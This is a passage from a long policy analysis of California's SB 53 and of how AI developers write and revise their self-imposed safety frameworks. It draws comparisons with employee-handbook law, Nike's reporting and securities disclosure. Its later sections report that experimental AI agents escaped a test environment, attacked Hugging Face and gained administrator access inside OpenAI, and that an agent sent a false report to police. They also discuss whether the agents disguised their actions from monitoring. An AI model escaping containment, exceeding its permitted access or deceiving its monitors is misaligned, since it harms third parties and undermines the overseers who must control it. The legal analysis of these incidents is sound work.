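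According to Forlini, OpenAI had not published a tier for any of these models in any of the document's four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Their system cards had no sections for these categories either. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected particularly to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment, since models had recently escaped from their test environments.

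OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the compliance document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. That description does not reduce the compliance document's legal force, because OpenAI chose that document as its framework under SB 53.

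#### What OpenAI had promised

The allegation about missing tiers is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI says in the compliance document that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a model's remaining risk. It promises to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but does not expressly promise to publish the tier itself, and it has not defined any tiers for manipulation. Forlini also reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but in the document OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards that suit the model and its use.

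For cyberattacks, the missing label probably did little harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and anyone who compared the definitions of Critical and Tier 3 could work out that the model belonged in Tier 3.

OpenAI's position is harder to defend on loss of control. It says in the compliance document that it currently estimates how likely and severe these risks are. SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model. If OpenAI had assessed loss of control for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it had not, its practice did not match its framework.

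OpenAI could reply that most of its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, or that it published the relevant information under another heading. *Path to Astra* has a section on alignment and monitoring, for example, and the promise allows for "other reporting". A court would have to decide whether that material gave details of a loss-of-control assessment or only covered a related subject.

#### How a compliance document can go wrong

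OpenAI wrote this document for regulators, and its legal department oversees updates to it. Even so, a watchdog accused the company of breaking it less than four months after publication. Gallagher had argued that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own framework because it had designed the framework to be easy to meet. The OpenAI case suggests that a company can be accused of breaking even undemanding promises if its staff do not check each release against them.

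Having two documents may make omissions more likely. If the people who test models work mainly from the Preparedness Framework, they can complete every step in it and still leave out something that appears only in the legal text. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, since the older framework has no matching category.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted to avoid embarrassment. Adding a tier to a system card would take little work, but the public would learn from a Tier 2 rating for loss of control that a model could reliably evade detection. OpenAI has not said anything that shows which explanation is right, or whether it just thought the document did not require it to publish tiers.

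### What the separation protects

Separate documents could let companies keep making ambitious promises. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic says that it will keep to the safeguards it describes in each Risk Report, or track and report any noteworthy departures. A lawyer who had to defend every sentence in court might advise the company to describe fewer safeguards. If the policy is not the framework that SB 53 requires, the company can be more forthcoming without risking a penalty under that law for each promise.

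This protection is worth little if the fine is the only concern. In the earlier invented model, a firm that clearly promises full strictness faces an expected penalty of $100,000 when the fine is $1 million. If the firm already planned to make that promise in its voluntary policy, it would gain by repeating it in the compliance document if being legally bound earned it extra trust worth more than $100,000.

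Higher legal costs would make separating the two documents more attractive, but firms would still risk deception cases and private lawsuits over the voluntary policy.

Having separate documents also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known voluntary promise, the commitment to pause, in version 3.0, about two months after it published the compliance document. But the same version introduced public Risk Reports, which Williams and Freund think contain broadly the same information as the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state. Anthropic was therefore willing to promise to publish information that the Act does not require it to make public, although it might have done so with a single document too.

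The main objection to separate documents is that the public may give a company credit for one while the state can enforce only the other. Gallagher describes Anthropic's arrangement as detailed commitments that are not legally binding, alongside a binding policy that is "vague and discretionary". A reader could confuse the two after reading Anthropic's announcement of the compliance document, in which the company welcomed SB 53 as a way to stop developers from quietly abandoning their existing transparency practices, but also said that its best-known safety policy would stay voluntary.

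A firm can commit to less in its enforceable compliance document than in the one it advertises. How much less depends partly on how much detail California expects in the compliance document. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes this among the choices the state makes as it begins to implement the Act.

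## Whether enforcement itself changes what firms write

Privacy policies grew longer and harder to read after the FTC began punishing false ones, and AI developers loosened many of their commitments in the years around SB 53. Neither trend shows that enforcement changed the wording, because too much else changed at the same time.

Few privacy policies are older than the FTC's first cases, and AI frameworks have an even shorter history. Between the first frameworks in 2023 and the start of SB 53 in 2026, developers faced stronger rivals, prepared for European rules and learned which of their tests didn't work. A developer that deleted a test might have feared the Attorney General, wanted to keep up with a competitor, or found the test useless, and comparing the two versions of its framework would not show which. For the same reason, Zhu's finding that silent revisions did not become rarer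 after SB 53 doesn't show whether the law had an effect.

The Act also leaves researchers without a good comparison group. The obvious candidates are developers just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there are very few of them. A developer that expects to cross the threshold next year also already has a reason to write cautiously.

A better test needs a legal change at a known date that affects some firms and not others. As an invented example, suppose a state's courts start enforcing a certain kind of promise, and the share of firms making it falls from 60% to 40%, while in a neighbouring state with no legal change it falls from 60% to 55%. Enforcement then explains about 15 points of the 20-point fall, provided that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimate would be too low if national companies used one document everywhere, because firms in the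 second state would also be reacting to the change.

### Staff handbooks

In every American state except Montana, an employer can dismiss someone hired for an indefinite period without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it (Estlund 2002). Lawyers call this employment at will. Many large employers nevertheless wrote in their staff handbooks that they dismissed people only for good cause, and most courts treated these statements as company policy that created no legal duty.

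Charles Toussaint testified that Blue Cross gave him a personnel manual in 1967, on the day it hired him, after he asked about job security. The manual promised dismissal "for just cause only", after warnings and a hearing. Five years later the company told him to resign without following all of those steps. A jury awarded him about $73,000. In *Toussaint v Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices upheld the award. They reasoned that an employer announces such policies to get a cooperative and loyal workforce, so it can't treat them as non-binding once it has had that benefit. The promise could bind the employer even if the employee had not negotiated it and did not know its details.

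The majority also explained how employers could avoid liability. It noted that an employer with no personnel policies creates no expectations, and that Blue Cross could have asked new staff to acknowledge that they served at the company's will.

In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manual's promise of job security could bind a drug company that had dismissed an engineer. The company had almost always honoured its manual while believing that it had no legal duty to do so. The court said it would regret it if employers became reluctant to issue manuals. It added that an employer that did not want to be bound need only state prominently that the manual contained "no promise of any kind" and that the employer could dismiss anyone with or without good cause.

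Other states followed at different times, and some refused. *Disclaimers of Wrongful Discharge Liability* (Phillips, 1992) reports that by 1992 at least 34 states had accepted some liability for employers' statements about dismissal. Missouri's highest court rejected the idea in 1988. The rulings therefore come close to the test described above, and a researcher with enough old handbooks could compare those from Michigan and Missouri before and after 1980.

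#### What employers did next

Some employers reacted quickly. Storer Broadcasting's 1980 policy digest said that the company could discharge employees "for cause". In January 1981, seven months after *Toussaint*, Storer replaced this with a statement that employment was at the company's will. In 1984, after the Arizona Supreme Court had made handbooks enforceable, an Arizona bank disclaimed any duty to show cause. When the bank laid off an employee three years later, a federal court held that the employee could no longer have reasonably relied on the old manual.

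The best count of such changes comes from Schulte (1990), in *A Study of Policies and Practices for Discharging At-Will Employees*. Schulte interviewed personnel executives at all 13 of Michigan's four-year public universities about the staff who had neither a union nor an individual contract. The executives described their written policies in 1989 and in 1979, the year before *Toussaint*:

| Written provision | Universities with it in 1979 | Universities with it in 1989 |
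|---|---|---|
| Employment is at will | 0 | 4 |
| The handbook is not a contract | 1 | 4 |
| The university may change the contents | 2 | 7 |
| Dismissal requires just cause | 7 | 7 |
| Formal grievance procedure | 9 | 11 |

The universities added disclaimers and rights of amendment, but as many promised just cause at the end of the decade as at the beginning. They also seem to have taken more care with disciplinary cases, as nine of the 13 executives said managers were spending at least 25% more time on documentation for them.

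This is weak evidence that the ruling had an effect. Schulte did not compare these universities with any in another state, and the executives had to remember policies from ten years earlier. For 1979, seven of them either did not know whether the handbook disclaimed being a contract or said the question did not apply, so part of the apparent increase could come from better records or new handbooks. The published 1979 percentages for the at-will clause add up to less than 50 percent.

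The wider evidence supports the same conclusion but is less systematic. Phillips wrote that employers "consistently attempt to contract away" their liability and had been fairly successful at it. Phillips based that judgment on court cases and legal commentary, which contain little about employers that kept their promises and never had a dispute. According to Burns, writing for an employers' association, advisers in Michigan have encouraged employers since the 1980s to declare that employment is at will, that the handbook is not a contract and that the employer can change it at its discretion.

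#### Why some employers promised more

Other firms added protections during the same period. About a third of companies with at least 100 employees had a formal complaint procedure for nonunion staff in 1984, up from 10–15% in 1979, according to figures Edelman (1990) cites in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*. Sutton, Dobbin and colleagues (1994), in *The Legalization of the Workplace*, followed nearly 300 employers from 1955 to 1985 and linked the spread of disciplinary hearings and grievance procedures to uncertainty about equal-opportunity law.

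The kind of legal threat probably explains much of this difference. An employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by saying it never promised a hearing, but a record of fair hearings may help it. A claim like Toussaint's depends on the handbook, so a disclaimer can defeat it. Firms therefore have a reason to promise less when liability depends on the promise, and may promise more when liability depends on their conduct.

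Disclaimers also have drawbacks for firms. Wayland, Clay and Payne (1993) surveyed job seekers for *Employment‐at‐Will Statements* and found that applicants preferred employers that did not include at-will statements in the hiring process, because they associated the statements with greater risk and less concern for staff. People do not always act on the preferences they report, but this is some evidence that a firm loses value by withdrawing a promise.

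Employers may have accepted that drawback to avoid a fairly small danger. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared published cases from six states with articles in personnel and legal journals, and found that the journals greatly exaggerated the threat from handbook claims. Estlund likewise argues that employers overestimate their exposure to lawsuits. She writes that many disclaim job security and then behave as though they still had to justify each dismissal.

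This weakens the argument that SB 53's small fines will have little effect on frameworks, because a company's response depends on what its lawyers believe a breach would cost, and they may overestimate that. But it also suggests that a firm can weaken the text of its framework without changing its conduct much.

#### Changing a handbook with notice

Storer fired Kenneth Bankey, a salesman who had worked there for thirteen years, two months after changing its policy. A jury awarded him $55,000. On appeal, a federal court asked the Michigan Supreme Court whether an employer that had promised to fire employees only for just cause could withdraw that promise from existing staff if it had never reserved the right to do so.

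The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bankey v. Storer* (formally *In re Certified Question*, 1989) that an employer could revoke a job-security policy without each employee's consent. The court observed that policies are by nature open to change, and that requiring consent would leave a company with different rules for different people, depending on when each was hired. It reasoned that a promise the employer can revoke still has value, since unions bargain hard for job security in contracts that expire after a few years.

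However, the court required the employer to give reasonable notice to everyone affected and not to act in bad faith, for example by suspending the policy just long enough to dismiss one person. The answer might be different for benefits that employees had already earned, such as pensions. One justice added separately that someone who had worked under the old policy for a long time might deserve a remedy.

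These conditions are stricter than SB 53's rules on amendment. In Michigan, a change could take effect only with notice, whereas SB 53 appears to let a developer publish a material change after it takes effect. SB 53 also does not expressly ban loosening a rule for one model and then restoring it.

### Nike's missing report

In the late 1990s, Nike issued press releases and wrote to newspapers and universities to defend itself against reports of low pay and abuse in its suppliers' Asian factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998, alleging that some of these statements were false. He did not claim any personal loss, because California's consumer law then allowed private citizens to sue on behalf of the public.

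Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, which the US Constitution protects strongly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court disagreed, four to three. It held that Nike had made factual claims about its own business to potential customers, so the statements were commercial speech, and false commercial speech has no constitutional protection. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the issue. The parties settled in September, before any court had decided whether Nike's statements were false. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

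Nike published a social responsibility report in 2001. After the California ruling, it decided not to release the next one and limited its public statements on the subject. It resumed reporting in April 2005, disclosing the names and addresses of more than 700 factories that made its products.

This is the clearest example of a firm choosing silence, because Nike itself blamed the ruling. But Nike is only one company, and it had an interest in showing harm. It was asking the US Supreme Court to protect its statements, and withholding a report supported its argument that the California ruling discouraged companies from speaking.

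Nike's return to publishing is harder to explain. The settlement had removed the immediate danger but left the California precedent in place. In November 2004, the state's voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private lawsuits under the consumer law to people who had lost money or property. Nike may have waited for that protection, or it may have decided that silence was hurting its reputation. The ruling did not permanently stop it from publishing facts that others could check.

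A large AI developer could not respond in the same way with its safety framework, because SB 53 requires one. It could still withhold voluntary material, such as a research paper on a failed safeguard or an executive interview about how the company tests its models.

### Company rules in negligence cases

A firm's private rules can also be used against it in court. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store, and her lawyers used Wal-Mart's manual, which told staff how to deal with spills. The trial judge instructed the jury that Wal-Mart's rules tended to show what the company itself regarded as ordinary care.

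The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It explained that the test for negligence is what a reasonably careful person would have done, and that a company may choose to do more. A shop that tells its staff to inspect the floor every ten minutes is not necessarily careless if they inspect it every fifteen. The court thought its approach would encourage firms to follow best practices without turning those practices into legal duties. A jury could still consider the manual along with the other evidence.

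Minnesota's highest court had gone further in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), where it refused to admit a streetcar company's rules at all. The judges feared that the more carefully a company wrote its rules, the worse off it would be in court.

Other courts have found this unconvincing. Massachusetts courts allowed juries to consider a company's safety rules in *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1904), and California courts allowed them to consider a police department's driving rules in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). A rule written before an accident is useful evidence that the organisation knew about a danger and considered a precaution practical. Firms also have good reason to keep such rules even if a jury may see them, because a shop without a procedure for spills will probably have more falls and more lawsuits.

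The judges in these opinions were predicting how firms would behave, since none of the opinions relied on a count of company manuals. Because states are split, researchers could test the prediction by comparing similar businesses on either side of a state border, if they could obtain enough internal manuals.

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, even if it took reasonable care. The Indiana court refused to hold Wal-Mart to its own rules in this way. If using high standards as evidence against companies discourages them from setting such standards, making the standards binding should discourage them more. But the Act caps the penalty for each violation and lets only the Attorney General seek it, while an injured customer can sue Wal-Mart for the full cost of an injury.

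### Forecasts to investors

The best statistical evidence comes from securities law. American companies must publish audited accounts, but they can choose whether to forecast next year's profits. If a forecast proves badly wrong and the share price falls, investors may sue. The risk of a lawsuit has changed at known dates, so researchers can compare the number of forecasts before and after each change.

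Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 class actions over companies' disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005, and found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued. The lawsuits may not have caused this, because they usually follow bad news, which can make the future harder to predict and lead to a change of management. Either could reduce forecasting even if the company had no fear of being sued again.

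*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) had a stronger design. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted laws that made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. Because the states acted in different years, the study could compare firms whose risk of such suits had just fallen with firms whose risk had not yet changed. The first group issued more profit forecasts, filed more voluntary announcements and wrote longer discussions of their results. The effect was concentrated among firms that had faced the greatest risk, as one would expect if litigation had been discouraging disclosure.

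A third test comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a federal law that created a safe harbour from private lawsuits for companies that accompany a forecast with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 companies. More of them issued forecasts in the year after the reform, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The law took effect nationwide at once, so there were no unaffected companies to compare them with. The paper instead showed that the increase was larger among companies with a higher risk of lawsuits.

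#### Results in the other direction

Two later studies found that firms disclose *less* when the risk of a lawsuit falls. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, used three legal events that changed the risk for some firms and not others. Compared with unaffected firms, affected firms issued fewer forecasts when their risk fell and more when it rose. Naughton, Rusticus, Wang and Yeung (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, used a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that protected many foreign companies from American investors' lawsuits. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States then reduced their voluntary disclosures.

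The likely reason is that investors can sue over silence as well as over statements. If a company knows in March that its profits will collapse and says nothing until June, everyone who buys shares in between has a possible complaint. An early warning reduces the number of those buyers and their losses. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has reason to announce bad news early and to avoid optimistic forecasts. Which effect is stronger may depend on the type of lawsuit a legal change affects. Derivative suits concern directors' duties to the company, while the later studies concern investors' own claims, so the conflicting results do not necessarily refute one another.

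Investors can check a forecast within months and measure what they lost if it was wrong, but neither is usually possible with a promise to test an AI model carefully. Still, the 1995 safe harbour suggests that SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith may also lead developers to disclose more, because they would not be penalised for an honest mistake.

### When a firm cannot stay silent

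Employers do not have to issue handbooks, Nike did not have to report on its suppliers, and companies do not have to forecast profits. Saying nothing is therefore safer for them than for a large AI developer.

| Field | Response to enforcement | Could the firm stay silent? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbooks | Mostly disclaimers and rights of amendment | Yes | Many examples, but only a tiny before-and-after survey |
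| Social responsibility reports | Temporary silence | Yes | One company |
| Internal safety rules | None measured | Usually | Judges' predictions |
| Profit forecasts | Fewer forecasts in some studies, more in others | Yes | Large samples and several legal changes, with conflicting results |

The closest match to SB 53 is another part of securities law. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Many had already done so voluntarily to qualify for the 1995 safe harbour. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that before the requirement, companies with a high risk of lawsuits described more risks, updated their descriptions more and wrote them more readably than other companies did. Afterwards the gap closed, mainly because companies with a low risk of lawsuits improved their descriptions.

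A duty to publish can therefore improve the text of firms that had little reason to write carefully, which fits Anthropic's hope that SB 53 will raise the standard of weaker developers. But a risk description is a warning, so adding to it usually protects a company from lawsuits, while each promise a developer adds to a safety framework increases its liability. Companies might respond to SB 53 by describing risks at greater length without making firmer commitments.

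Employee handbooks are the better guide to how enforcement may change the promises themselves. Employers rarely needed to withdraw a handbook, because a few sentences could make it unenforceable. SB 53 doesn't let developers go that far. A framework that disclaimed every commitment would hardly count as a set of "protocols", and a developer must comply with what it publishes whether or not it calls the document a contract. Developers can still limit their commitments in narrower ways, as with OpenAI's phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and Anthropic's separate voluntary policy. Similarly, Michigan's universities kept promising just cause while more of them reserved the right to change their handbooks.

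## Finding and proving a breach

Before a court can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, the state has to prove what the framework required on the relevant date, what the developer did, and that the two differ. In a civil case, it normally has to show that each is more likely true than not.

Suppose a framework promises that an employee will look at every security alert from a test within an hour. The state finds the version that applied on May 3 and obtains a log showing that an alert arrived at 2 a.m. that day and nobody opened it until 11 a.m. The state can easily compare the log with the promise because the promise contains a number. It can usually find the right version too, although some developers have replaced or withdrawn old ones.

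Outsiders may not know that the log exists. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted text of its published documents for five years, but has no similar rule for records that would show whether the developer followed those documents. If the log is missing, the state can't simply assume a breach, because an employee might have checked the alert without recording it.

### Who can see the evidence

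| | What the framework required | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The published text, without redacted parts and sometimes without old versions | Whatever the developer reports or a victim notices |
| Staff | The full text and the internal procedures behind it | Their own part of the work |
| Outside evaluators | The published text and anything else the developer shares | What the developer lets them examine |
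| State | The full text, if it demands it | Records and testimony, if the developer or a court provides them |

Members of the public mostly find breaches by comparing documents. The Midas Project did this both times it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, first over GPT-5.3-Codex and later over missing risk tiers. The method works well for finding what a developer failed to publish, but it would rarely reveal that a safeguard the developer described was never switched on. It also tends to catch the developers that publish most, since a thin system card gives critics little to compare.

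Employees are better placed to notice a breach, though few of them see everything. An engineer who knows that monitoring was off during a test may not know that the framework promised it, and a lawyer who knows the framework may not have seen the test. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute.

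SB 53 helps those other employees indirectly by making a departure from the framework a violation of state law, so reporting one should qualify for the general protection. An employee who reported a departure from a purely voluntary policy would have a weaker claim, unless the company had also misled people about it.

#### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators can sometimes examine material that the public can't. For example, an evaluator allowed to read a developer's internal monitoring records might find that the monitoring is weaker than the company's published account suggests.

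The evaluator could publish its conclusion while keeping the records confidential, but readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust. A state would need to get the records from the developer to use them in court.

An unfavourable review does not necessarily prove a breach. A developer that promises only to publish a risk report keeps that promise by publishing one, even if an evaluator finds the report unconvincing.

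Even an evaluator with access to a firm's records might not be able to find a breach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the monitoring system misses an event, the records may show nothing unusual.

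### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint.

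OpenAI discovered the attack late, which makes it harder to establish what the company did, because even OpenAI may not have known at the time. Later inquiries by OpenAI and others found similar incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that these incidents affected databases of widely used code, foreign government databases holding health information, and OpenAI's internal systems, where agents gained administrator-level access.

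Officials have described even the basic event differently. The Pennsylvania Attorney General says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, while California describes models that should have stayed inside a research environment. The difference would matter in a case about a framework, because developers often promise different safeguards for releasing a model and for using it internally.

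#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but California said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
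- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

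The state's conclusion looks right for the first three. The attack was plainly a loss of control, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests the damage came close to the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The fourth is more debatable. Escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deception, so the answer depends on whether the agents disguised their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for evaluations would help OpenAI only if it had designed the test to elicit deception, and a test of hacking ability would not qualify. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Settling these points would require detailed records of the agents' behaviour, but the developer holds those records and initially decides whether to report.

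The vetoed SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold. Its definition included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, when this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

Pho's headline is accurate about incident reports but too broad for the whole Act. A large developer has to follow its framework whether or not anyone is hurt, and the framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. If OpenAI promised a particular safeguard for the July tests in its SB 53 framework and failed to apply it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

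### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that a state can make before suing. The state was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

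Five days earlier, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models. It ended the pause on October 1, the day after the subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The state therefore had little chance, before training resumed, to learn what had gone wrong.

The state says it also learned little afterwards. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena. A state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time. Suing gives the state stronger tools, because it can question employees under oath and a judge can punish a party that improperly withholds evidence.

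Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to it.

#### The laws the state chose

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The penalties that Headwaters Wire describes, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, come from the Unfair Competition Law, so the state does not appear to be seeking SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million.

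The state could still rely on SB 53, even though the caption omits it, by suing under the Unfair Competition Law. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. Under the word "unlawful", a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another statute. The state could therefore argue that breaking an SB 53 framework is an unlawful practice, and seek remedies that SB 53 itself does not provide.

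According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. The Framework is a voluntary policy, and OpenAI had designated a different document under SB 53, so a claim under that Act would probably have begun with an argument about which document counted. A deception claim avoids that argument because OpenAI made public assurances in both documents.

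| Legal basis | What the state has to prove | Role of OpenAI's published words | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an SB 53 framework | OpenAI departed from the framework that applied | They are the rule | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Deception under the Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | They are the alleged wrong | Up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, a court order and loss of profits |
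| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares | They may show what OpenAI knew | Whatever it takes to remove the danger |

The deception claim is structured much like a framework case. The state needs to show what OpenAI told people about its monitoring and secure test environments, and what it actually had. It can use any public statement, but it must also persuade the court that the public would have understood the statement as a factual assurance. OpenAI might reply that its general claims about robust safeguards were opinions or descriptions of its aims.

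Nuisance law does not depend on a promise. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to hold companies liable for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous for use inside homes. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, and Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. OpenAI could argue that the attack is over, so there is no continuing nuisance to remove. The state's answer is that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times and that its testing still endangers other people's computers.

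OpenAI's own statements matter under this claim too. The complaint points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A framework that describes a risk in detail could be used in the same way. Careful warnings can protect a company against claims by its investors, but here they could help the state prove that OpenAI knew what might happen.

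#### What the claims could cost

How the $2,500 penalty compares with SB 53's $1 million depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $200,000 for each defendant. It would take 400 violations to reach $1 million.

Penalties in deception cases can be very large because a court may count each misleading communication separately. California won about $302 million in penalties from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation. OpenAI made its assurances to a very large audience, although a court need not count every reader as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost more than the penalties.

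#### What the choice of laws implies

The state's choice weakens the idea that AI developers are bound only by their own published commitments. Bonta did not need SB 53 to sue, and a developer that had never written a framework could still face a nuisance claim. The choice also suggests that a self-written rule is of limited use after an incident its author did not plan for. A case based on a framework covers only the duties written in it, while the state's broader claims allow it to challenge how OpenAI ran its tests.

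The written commitments were still of some use to the state. The Preparedness Framework gave it a specific description of monitoring to compare with what happened. Without that description, the state would have to rely more on experts to explain what careful monitoring looks like. Under the nuisance claim, a weaker promise might even have helped the state, as evidence of carelessness.

The state may also have left SB 53 out for more ordinary reasons. The Act was less than a year old, no court had interpreted its main terms, and lawyers generally prefer a statute with decades of decisions behind it. The state may also have lacked the records to prove a breach of the framework, and could try to add a claim if the lawsuit produces them.

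#### OpenAI's response and the stage of the case

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the incidents "misalignment" and said the company takes this seriously (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. That contradicts the state's account of the subpoena, and a judge may have to decide which is right by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

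No court has yet ruled on the complaint's allegations. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported Bonta's view that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" but reported no further step in court.

### Other cases and the FTC

Other plaintiffs are also using general laws. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). None of the eight is among the three states that have passed a law on frontier AI safety.

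Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, four days before California sued OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits cannot collect SB 53's penalties, so they want a judge to order the companies to change their conduct. Proposition 64 requires them to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult because their main concern is a danger that everyone faces.

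The FTC can demand information without accusing a company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It also asked how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits. Answers to orders like these could show that a company isn't doing what it promised. But this inquiry concerns children's use of chatbots, so it would not establish whether a developer had followed its framework for severe dangers.

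No developer appears to have paid a penalty for breaching a safety framework. California's SB 53 is still new, and New York's Act has not yet taken effect. The public accusations against OpenAI under SB 53 have come from a watchdog that cannot enforce it. California's largest case over AI safety is proceeding under older laws.

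## What can be added to self-written rules

A developer that wants to limit its liability under SB 53 can promise less, choose vaguer words, revise its framework without pointing out the change, or put its strict promises in a document that the state probably can't enforce. A legislature could add provisions to block these responses, but no single provision blocks all four, and some make another response more attractive.

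| Addition | Promising less | Vaguer wording | Unannounced revision | Split documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required content and a floor | Blocked below the floor | Blocked for whatever the floor covers | Open | Open above the floor |
| Independent audit | Open | Open, and possibly more attractive | Partly blocked | Open |
| List of changes with their direction | Open, but easy to see | Open, but easy to see | Blocked | Open unless the list covers both documents |
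| Notice before a change | Delayed | Delayed | Open unless the notice lists the changes | Delayed |
| A reason the regulator accepts | Blocked after the first version | Blocked if the regulator counts it as weakening | Blocked | Open for the voluntary document |
| Prior approval of the text | Blocked if the regulator has a standard to apply | Blocked on the same condition | Blocked | Open for the voluntary document |
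| Protection for extra promises | Less attractive | Less attractive | Open | Less attractive |

### Required content and a floor

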